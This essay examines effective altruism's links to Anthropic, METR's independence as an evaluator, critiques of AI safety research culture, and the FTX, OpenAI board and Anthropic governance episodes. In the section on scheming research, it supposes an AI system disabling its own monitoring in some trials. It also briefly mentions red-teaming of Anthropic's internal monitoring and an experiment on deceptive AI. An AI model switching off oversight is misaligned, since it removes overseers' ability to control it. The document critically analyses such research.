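The best-known link between Anthropic and EA is Giving What We Can's pledge to donate a tenth of one's income. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who have taken it, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Madata, a Greek news site, describes the same count as including investors, so it is unclear exactly who was counted.

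Even if all 50 still worked at Anthropic, they would make up less than 1% of its roughly 5,300 employees. But they include three of the seven founders, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) also names Amanda Askell, who works on the ethical principles behind Anthropic's Claude models, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The true number may be higher, since according to Transformer, dozens of other employees, and perhaps hundreds, have almost certainly signed.

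The Giving What We Can pledge is weak evidence of what its signatories think about AI. Amodei signed it as a student in 2010, when it concerned only poverty in developing countries. The organisation broadened it to "improving the lives of others" in 2014. Jacob Coxon, who later resigned from Anthropic in protest, also signed.

Attendance at events is better evidence of current interests. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The recruiters' registration suggests that Anthropic sees EA as a good place to find staff, and recruiting there will tend to bring in people who share some of EA's outlook.

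Dario and Daniela Amodei both distance themselves from EA, but another Anthropic founder, Ben Mann, published a 2019 post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". These statements are compatible, since people can leave a movement or stop using its name, but critics reasonably ask whether the founders' beliefs changed along with the label.

Family ties attract the most attention. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, and Askell was once married to William MacAskill. In Bovens's terms, a marriage is a problem for accountability when one spouse belongs to the forum that must question the other. MacAskill seems unlikely ever to have to judge Askell's work on Claude. Karnofsky's position is more awkward, because his former colleagues at Coefficient Giving decide whether to fund organisations that criticise or examine the company where he and his wife work. He no longer makes those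 decisions himself, but they may find it uncomfortable to fund an attack on a founder of their own organisation.

### METR and the companies it examines

Critics have focused on the evaluator METR, which began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that relies on New York Post reporting, says that Paul Christiano, who led the center, had been Dario Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI.

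In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, so that they could report incidents and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. He said Anthropic would begin at once. The proposal led to public argument about METR's independence. An evaluator can be independent of the company it reviews in its funding, its personal ties or its assumptions, and METR's position differs on each.

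METR is most independent in its funding. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. The donation rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual laboratory staff if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

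Some financial links remain. AI companies give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its tests and also uses for its own research and engineering. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the British government's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street, but also pooled funds run by organisations close to EA, such as Longview Philanthropy. The wording of METR's rule might not cover an Anthropic employee's gift to a pooled fund that later passed money to METR, because the fund's managers, not the employee, would have chosen to send it there.

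Evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in established industries. METR refuses company money, which avoids the kind of financial tie that accompanied false readings in Gujarat. But this leaves METR dependent on donors, and a developer that disliked its findings could still withdraw access.

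In September 2026, millions of people saw a post by Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleging that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help to fund Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself.

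Moskovitz's reply confirms that a charitable body connected to him holds shares in Anthropic, but not that the proceeds reach METR. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, though it ends with "many others". Even if the money does reach METR, Bass's allegation requires its staff to know about the link and soften their reports to protect the share price. It also requires people in the same network to exaggerate the danger of AI in the press and understate it in safety reviews. Both could raise the value of Anthropic's shares, but someone who believed the press stories would have little reason to falsify the reviews.

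The evidence of personal ties is much firmer, because METR disclosed them. It has said in its reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any power METR has over it.

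METR's published mission is the best evidence of shared assumptions. METR expects AI systems to be able to do most of what people can do, and warns that humanity could lose control of systems whose goals differ from its own. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with similar fears. An evaluator and a developer who share the same view of the danger may look for the same warning signs and both miss others. Rules about gifts and friendships would not correct this, nor would replacing METR employees who have friends at Anthropic with people who have none there but took the same courses.

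Shared assumptions and friendships have not prevented all criticism. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The Blaze is hostile, but it says only that METR's ties create opportunities for bias and doesn't name any METR finding that was changed by them.

To show actual bias, someone would have to compare METR's results with something else. A team with no ties to Anthropic could repeat METR's tests on the same model, as engineers repeated the factory readings in Gujarat, and see whether it reached a more alarming conclusion. Someone could also compare how METR treats OpenAI and Anthropic, since it has assessed models from both, but the results would be harder to interpret because the models differ and METR's staff have friends at more than one company.

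The absence of such proof is not an adequate defence of Anthropic, however. Accountants' rules bar certain relationships in advance because bias is hard to detect afterwards, even for the person who has it. METR's ties are therefore a good reason to ask for disclosure, for staff to withdraw from assessing their friends, and for a second opinion from outside the movement, but not a reason to assume that any particular METR report is false.

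## What observers and insiders report about criticism in the movement

People who share a syllabus, a funder and a circle of friends may still criticise one another well, and lists of grants and co-authors can't show whether they do. Some researchers have therefore studied how the movement develops its ideas and passes them on, and some members have described what happened when they objected.

### How assumptions reach newcomers

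The best-known outside study began in 2022, when Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton University, and four colleagues looked at whom the Future Fund was paying to work on AI safety. The fund was the philanthropy of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX had not yet collapsed. Their 2024 article in *First Monday* described an "epistemic community", a network of people with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. A notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, lists the four places where they saw this community at work: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

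Newcomers often encounter the movement's forums and career advice first. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many newcomers came from computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, started with a few blogs and moved on to the same books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then offered them a job board built around problems it had judged important, tractable and neglected. Readers can dispute those judgements, but a student looking for work receives them already made. Ahmed noted that AI safety had since received so much money that it no longer looked neglected.

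Forum researchers publish without peer review and build quickly on one another's posts. Anyone can write on LessWrong, but its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members. According to Transformer, the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership. Longino's condition of equal intellectual authority is hard to meet when insiders decide who may join the discussion.

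A forecasting question can contain an assumption. Anyone who estimates the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2100 has already accepted that a number is a sensible answer. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast with Ahmed and other critics, Hendrix (2024) recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer once went round a room of experts asking each for a probability of doom. Members complain about such estimates too, and one wrote on EA's forum that people put made-up numbers into a simple model, get a frightening result and present it as a forecast.

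Still, events can contradict a forecast, as they did with the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI progress. Nobody can yet check the extinction estimates this way, so Ahmed's worry applies much more strongly to them.

She complains that the research papers define safety too loosely for anyone to show a measurable gain. Engineers can show that an aircraft is safe because they know what it is for and where it will fly, and her colleagues in computer science object that much alignment work is not tied to a known use or setting. Funding also spreads the movement's ideas. Prize sponsors choose the questions that strangers will spend weeks on, and some professors who used Future Fund grants to buy time away from teaching thought of them as ordinary research money.

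Ahmed and colleagues explain how beliefs spread, not whether those beliefs are false. Their evidence of missing checks is more telling. After one of Ahmed's talks, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry must. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had instead seen people on the forums advise one another not to mention a link to EA. A forum in Bovens's sense, meaning a body that holds others to account, can't question links it doesn't know about.

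Her own idea of which risks are speculative also needs scrutiny, as do the assumptions of other critics from outside the movement. In 2024 she doubted that rules on AI-assisted bioweapons would achieve much, partly because instructions had long been online. The following year OpenAI raised its rating of its own models' risk in this area to "high", though a company's rating doesn't prove that she was wrong.

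The paper prompted little debate on LessWrong. The first commenters said its abstract was hard to read and lacked a clear main point.

### Self-taught experts

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, drew on more than 200 interviews to compare EA's work on tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety. They argue that EA's members fund experts and also contest who counts as an expert, by producing their own rankings, forecasts and cost estimates.

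Specialists coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" to win attention for illnesses overshadowed by HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, included those three in the same calculation as the neglected diseases because he considered them underfunded too. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on these diseases. One interviewee remarked that the main advocates for EA's causes were all self-taught, but thought they had largely made up for their lack of formal training. Another wondered how far a clever non-expert could get by reading.

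Outsiders corrected some of this work. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate of the benefits of deworming pills after Cochrane, a British charity that reviews medical evidence, found serious errors in the figures behind it, which came from an expert source.

The movement could admit this mistake, despite having much the same outlook, because someone else had the data and methods to expose it. Nobody can run a trial to test whether an intervention prevents extinction, and one interviewee called the expected values in longtermist arguments "kind of like magic numbers". This comparison suggests that a lack of outside evidence protects a mistaken estimate as much as shared belief does, and that AI safety has both problems.

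### The quarrel over origins

In the same issue of *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the movement's ideas to a set of older ones they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The core of the argument, Torres, who spent ten years in these circles, told Hendrix, is that profit explains what most companies do but only half or less of why the leading AI companies exist. DeepMind's founders believed that superintelligence would be the turning point of history before Google saw money in it, and people with similar ideas started OpenAI and Anthropic. Torres concludes that without those ideas, hardly anyone would be trying to build AGI.

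Gebru and Torres also object to the movement's ideas. They connect its esteem for intelligence with early twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed mental worth, and say its vocabulary misleads the public. Most people take "existential risk" to mean the death of everyone, but many writers in the field also count a future in which humanity survives and never reaches its technological potential. A voter who supports preventing extinction has not agreed to the further goal of reaching that potential.

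Much of the history is accurate, since several of the movement's founders did come from the Extropians' mailing list. But a belief with disreputable origins can be true, and this one has other origins too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of a catastrophe in which machines dominate people in 1960, before the rationalist and effective altruist movements existed.

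The transhumanist James Hughes replied in 2023 that the acronym lumps together people who disagree and ignores a left-wing tradition within transhumanism. EA's origins in global poverty work and the long dispute between Yudkowsky's followers and Open Philanthropy support his first point. Torres concedes that many staff at the AI companies reject the vision or have never heard of it, and Torres has contacts at DeepMind who criticise it.

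The argument is more useful for showing what the movement leaves undiscussed. Torres says that even those most afraid of AGI want to build it once it is safe, which fits the small 2025 LessWrong poll, where voters strongly disagreed that AGI should never be built. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue with Jacob Metcalf, would rather have engineers build AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can more easily understand and control a system with one purpose. A safety team that takes general-purpose AI for granted may improve its safeguards for years without having to address her objection.

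In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) looked for other omissions in 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this contrast comes from the method. A language model sorted each paper into a single field, and its instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would rarely count as safety research.

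The wording of the 254 papers about race is a better test, and only three of them described the harm in the language of safety. The division has practical effects. Silva points out that most frontier safety frameworks, in which developers say which dangers they test for and how they will respond, don't include discrimination among the dangers that trigger a response. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover it, so the other developers chose to leave it out.

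### Signing chimpanzees and unverified papers

In the 1960s and 1970s psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported that the animals could combine signs to say new things. Herbert Terrace, who had led one such project, with a chimpanzee named Nim, reviewed the recordings and concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly copied his teachers or responded to their prompts. The researchers had been sincere and fond of their animals, and they had relied heavily on striking anecdotes.

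In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute warned about research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. Transformer quotes their concern that worried researchers "may be naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". They added that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming that AI schemes.

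Suppose a team orders an AI system to reach its goal no matter what, gives it a way to switch off its monitoring, and finds that it does so in 5 of 100 trials. A reader who expects AI to rebel will attribute this to a hidden drive, while another will think the system followed a reckless order. To tell which explanation is right, the team would have to repeat the trials without the order, and with a harmless step in place of the switch. A colleague who finds the hidden drive obvious may not think to ask for either check.

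Summerfield and colleagues took the danger seriously and asked for better evidence of it. They therefore shared the movement's goal but doubted one of its expectations, the combination that works best in Hong and Page's model. Terrace is also an encouraging example, because he weakened the claims about chimpanzees more than any other critic and had done such research himself.

Some insiders think the problem begins with assumptions made before any experiment. In October 2025 a LessWrong post, *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, asked what people starting a field of AI welfare could learn from AI safety. Drexler, who had long argued that AI might develop as a collection of services, wrote in response that AI safety had adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma". He argued that evolution shaped animals to struggle for survival but AI systems have no such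 history, so nobody should assume that capable ones will behave like animals.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure research practice directly. He scored ten alignment papers on whether they showed five signs of careful work:

| Sign of careful work | Papers that showed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
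| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Reports results completely | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 |

Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot admit their limits, so their authors are not hiding their doubts. Independent checking looks much weaker, since none of the ten papers had it, but Navaie scored them alone and the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 28%. New papers also have trouble meeting this standard because other teams can seldom replicate a result before it is published, although authors could ask outsiders to attack or audit a claim first. Navaie has not scored papers from other fields in the same way, and he says that mainstream AI research has little independent verification either. The pilot therefore gives reason to worry about alignment research, but doesn't show that ideology causes the weakness.

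He proposes a code of eight principles under which researchers would document their claims so that others can check them. The principles include independent verification and a systematic record of uncertainty. The code has a scoring guide for journals, funders and laboratories, and four levels of disclosure, since some findings would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full. It does not certify AI systems as safe.

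When scorers tried the guide on eight papers, their agreement had a kappa of 0.79. A kappa of 0 means scorers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The papers scored close to zero on keeping a systematic record of uncertainty, which is a stricter test than including a paragraph about limitations.

Getting laboratories to adopt the code is the harder problem. A laboratory that follows it alone spends time on checks and exposes its weaknesses while its rivals do neither, so Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem. The code would also catch a missing replication more easily than it would catch an assumption that both teams share.

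Some of this isolation is a response to real faults in academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that publishing through even a fast conference takes three months, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years in other fields. Academic reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to do their reviews. But the AI researcher David Krueger has listed weaker reasons that people in the movement gave him for avoiding the usual venues, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Language researchers say that, as a result, newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI systems' internal workings, keep rediscovering known methods.

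### Members who objected

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, who had earlier criticised EA's preference for value-aligned people, published "Democratising Risk" with Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that the study of existential risk rested on a "techno-utopian" outlook that most people don't hold, and that the public should have more say in which dangers matter.

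In a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised EA's central figures might lose their funding. She said that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA. Some readers replied that the paper was weak, which would also explain hostile reviews. Outsiders can't judge because they can't see the reviews. Cremer called for more and smaller funding bodies, protection for whistleblowers, and money for critics.

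Soon afterwards, in 2022, EA organisers offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement, whether or not she had prompted them, and received hundreds of entries. The top prizes went to a review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, a review of a well-known method for forecasting advanced AI, and an essay on population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value lives that may never exist.

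An essay about financial conflicts of interest, which warned of the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, won no prize. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. Other readers voted down a comment that gave reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, and the commenter eventually deleted it. FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange, went bankrupt that November.

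About ten members took up this example in 2023 in a critique of more than 20,000 words, which is also the source of the complaint about how members use "value-aligned". They praised EA for welcoming what they called shallow critiques, which propose technical adjustments in the group's own language. But they said it resisted deep critiques, which question basic practices, criticise prominent people or sound as if an outsider wrote them. They said critics had learned to flatter, add constant caveats or disguise objections as naive questions.

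These critics also stayed anonymous. They accepted that grantmakers sincerely meant to fund people who disagreed with them, but thought it rational not to rely on that promise, because the grantmakers had similar backgrounds and talked to one another. If critical work is missing from the list of grants, the list doesn't show whether critics were afraid to apply or funders were biased against them. The critics proposed structural reform instead of reassurance, but three years later the field still had one main grantmaker.

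For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean also asked his 17 interviewees what big mistakes the AI safety community had made:

| Mistake | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Relied too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Was too insular | 8 |
| Communicated badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helped to bring the leading AI companies into being | 5 |
| Deferred too much to a few thinkers | 4 |
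| Was too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Called for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglected the public and government policy | 3 |

The question invited complaints, and an expert who didn't mention a mistake may still have agreed that it was one. Even so, several experts made fundamental criticisms of the movement on the record. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong. Adam Gleave thought the movement had quite possibly harmed the world. Richard Ngo said that its efforts to gain money and influence and to hire people who share its concerns looked like a bid for power, and that it should seek legitimacy by being open.

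Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical work because researchers then had no capable AI systems to experiment on. Experiments have since become much more common, and several interviewees welcomed the change. Criticism may have contributed to this shift, but better AI systems would probably have led to it anyway.

Filan was also unsure whether working inside companies or campaigning against them does more good. A reader remarked that the list of mistakes consists of two sides' complaints about each other. One side wants the movement to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, while the other thinks it has helped the AI companies too much.

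The choice of interviewees limits what the exercise can show. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a LessWrong post about the interviews, thought the 17 were culturally and financially less independent of Open Philanthropy than some other groups of experts. The insider post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes a related problem among newcomers, some of whom leave discussions confused about the argument but convinced of the conclusion. Senior members who have examined the case themselves can doubt it in public without much risk, but people who took the conclusion on trust are less able to argue against it and have more to lose by trying.

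### Which criticism wins prizes

The movement runs contests that pay strangers to criticise its ideas, which seems unusually open. The 2023 critique implies, however, that these contests let the movement feel open while it rewards objections that do not challenge its premises.

The prizes for AI forecasts are evidence against that answer. In 2022 the Future Fund offered large sums for arguments that would change its view of AI. It conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit to a mistake, so it arranged for superforecasters, chosen by an outside company, to reach their own verdicts. FTX's collapse ended the fund, but Open Philanthropy announced the winners of a similar contest in 2023. Three of the winning essays disputed the movement's central expectations about when powerful AI will come and how dangerous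 it will be. One first prize went to economists who argued that financial markets showed no sign of expecting transformative AI within decades. Another went to a researcher who rejected a popular comparison between AI training and human evolution, and a lower prize went to an essay that put the chance of AI systems becoming deceptive by default below 1%.

Cremer and Kemp's paper and the essay on conflicts of interest, the cases in which critics report trouble, both criticised leading figures or the sources of the money. Members of the movement seem readier to reward criticism of a forecast than of a donor. The evidence is a handful of cases, and hundreds of other entries to the 2022 contest also won nothing, some no doubt because they were weak. But this pattern would explain why insiders and critics describe the movement so differently. People on the forum are eager to argue about a probability,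 but when someone asks whether a benefactor is honest, friends would rather not discuss it.

Shared beliefs would then be only part of the cause. People in most organisations hesitate to criticise whoever pays them, whatever they think about AI. A prize obliges its sponsor only to pay the winner, so Open Philanthropy could reward an essay on deceptive AI without changing its grants. A funder could better show that it acts on criticism by reporting, a year after each contest, which grants it had changed because of the winning essays.

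## Three organisations under strain: FTX's charities, OpenAI and Anthropic

The movement's reluctance to question its donors harmed it most in the case of Sam Bankman-Fried. When Bankman-Fried was a student, the philosopher William MacAskill persuaded him to make as much money as he could and give it away. By early 2022 FTX appeared to have earned him more than $20 billion.

### FTX and the charities around it

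Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 and committed about $132 million through it in the first four months. That November, FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money and found much of it gone, because Bankman-Fried had secretly passed billions of dollars to his trading firm, Alameda Research. The fund's staff resigned together and warned grantees that it would probably fail to honour many of its promises.

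The people best placed to ask awkward questions had roles at both the donor and the charities. Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund and was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. MacAskill advised the fund and was a trustee too. A charity's board can act as a forum in Bovens's sense, by questioning where the money comes from. But to find out as a trustee whether FTX's money was sound, Beckstead would have had to question the fund he ran.

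Years before FTX collapsed, people who had left Alameda after a dispute in 2018 told leading effective altruists, including MacAskill and Beckstead, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and negligent, Time magazine reported in March 2023. Some leaders reportedly put the warnings down to an ordinary quarrel at a start-up.

The people who gave these warnings had much the same values as those who received them, since Alameda had recruited heavily among effective altruists who wanted to earn money for charity. Shared beliefs didn't stop them from objecting, and several gave up their jobs. But the people with the influence to act on their objections did not, and by 2022 those people stood to lose a great deal of money if the critics were right.

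Bankman-Fried's public reasoning might also have worried his grantees. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would repeatedly accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was broadly willing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that the world survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. The expected-value reasoning common in the movement can make such a bet look respectable, though many effective altruists reject it. Someone could also accept the bet in a thought experiment without ever stealing from a customer.

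Professional investors with no attachment to EA missed the fraud as well. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital put more than $200 million into FTX and later wrote the investment down to zero.

After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to find out what its people had known. The investigators held dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Halperin (2023), commenting for the investigators, pointed out that testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial supported this finding. Three of his associates, who had all pleaded guilty, testified that only they and he had known.

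If only four people knew of the fraud, a more varied board would probably not have uncovered it. But the warnings of 2018 were about Bankman-Fried's character, and Mintz's published finding doesn't cover how the movement's leaders responded to them. Effective Ventures withheld the details of the inquiry, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of people who had not agreed to publication. Its head, Zach Robinson, accepted that knowledge of the fraud wasn't the only concern. Some members thought it very unlikely that any leader had known of the fraud, but still demanded a wider inquiry into how EA's leaders had handled Bankman-Fried.

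The charity had also chosen and paid its own examiner, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. Nothing suggests that Mintz softened its findings, but outsiders can't check them because they can't read them.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated separately and looked at conflicts of interest between the trustees and their funders. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that the trustees set aside £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money and told the National Crime Agency that it might be criminal property. The regulator's favourable finding concerned the trustees' conduct after the trouble became public.

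Effective Ventures paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX in 2022. It tightened its checks on donors and announced that it would turn its projects into independent charities, partly because the collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping them in one organisation. Rebecca Kagan, a board member, had resigned because she thought there had been too little reform.

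Money and weak rules explain this case better than shared belief does. A rule barring anyone from managing a donor's grants while overseeing a charity that received them would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest without changing anyone's opinions. Shared belief probably made such a rule seem less necessary. In Van den Steen's model, managers monitor less when they think other people share their aims, and Bankman-Fried used the movement's language fluently.

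### OpenAI's board and its staff

Tasha McCauley, another Effective Ventures trustee, was also a director of OpenAI. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board kept control when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The directors' first duty was to humanity, and OpenAI told investors that it might never make a profit.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

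On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but giving almost no details. Within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and was offering them jobs. The directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, but Dario Amodei turned it down, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Altman was back by 22 November, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

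Many commentators blamed EA for Altman's dismissal, but the two directors with ties to the movement also needed the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo to reach a majority of the six-member board. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new directors approved to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal. It ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

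Toner gave a fuller account two months later. She said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board with no connection to the AI safety movement could have made the same kind of complaint about a chief executive who withheld information.

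Beliefs about safety may still have affected how far the directors were willing to go. The New York Times reported that when OpenAI's executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. That would follow from her duty as a director of the non-profit, but it was unlikely to win over employees who had heard little of the case against Altman. The staff also had money at stake, because a planned deal would have let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

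The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees and investors could leave. Some of the directors shared a concern about safety, but this did not give them control of the company. Loyalty to Altman and money explain most of the reversal of his dismissal, though the board's silence contributed. An oversight body that wants its decision to stand has to persuade the people it affects, and the directors seem to have prepared for the vote but not for its aftermath.

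In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist with long-standing ties to EA, reported that people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lasting promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worried about advanced AI, had refused, and estimated that the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and the company released former staff from their promises.

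Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and later joined Anthropic.

In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a right to warn about advanced AI. Eleven were from OpenAI and two, including Neel Nanda, were from Google DeepMind; six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to support open discussion of risk and to stop using contracts to silence criticism about it. They also wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and protection for people who went public after other routes had failed.

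Several of these people had joined the company because they feared what AI might do, and they accepted losses that colleagues without that motive had little reason to accept. This is good evidence that a shared mission helps employees hold leaders to account. Their success was limited. OpenAI dropped a contract clause that had become an embarrassment, but nobody could make it answer Leike's complaint about its priorities. Weak rules and money are enough to explain why departing staff stayed silent, since the clause threatened everyone who owned shares, whatever they thought about AI.

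### Anthropic's mission and who can enforce it

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by then. They designed a company that investors would find hard to divert from its purpose, and hired people who believed in that purpose. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, wrote in February 2026 that Dario Amodei gathers the staff twice a month for a talk known as the "Dario Vision Quest", and that people close to the company describe a cult-like atmosphere. Boris Cherny, one of Anthropic's lead engineers, told her that anyone there, if asked privately, would say they had come to make AI safe.

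Olson thinks this agreement explains Anthropic's commercial speed, because staff avoid the internal friction that slows larger companies. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees and said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January alone. Her account fits Van den Steen's model, which predicts such benefits for firms with shared beliefs. It also suggests a drawback, since some of that friction comes from colleagues who question whether a product should launch at all.

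Anthropic describes the same culture as one that invites correction. Reuters reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (The Straits Times) that the company told investors it had a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment". A scene Vox described in 2023 supports this. When Evan Hubinger presented an experiment on deceptive AI, Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned him not to assume that his hypothesis was true, because ordinary training might remove the deception. Kaplan questioned an expectation that many people in the movement hold, and did so in front of junior staff and a reporter.

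Anthropic's main formal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Vox found in 2023 that the first five trustees came disproportionately from EA. They included Paul Christiano; Neil Buddy Shah, formerly of GiveWell; Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures. Robinson was helping to oversee Anthropic while he dealt with the collapse of an Effective Ventures donor who had invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

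Of those five, only Shah remains. By July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, his fellow trustees were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court; and Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic had yet to name a fifth. The directors on the board's safety and risk committee also come from outside the movement: Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell worked in the White House during Donald Trump's first term.

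These appointments weaken the complaint that only like-minded people oversee Anthropic. The trust's powers are a harder question. On paper it elects a majority of the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains how the seven seats work:

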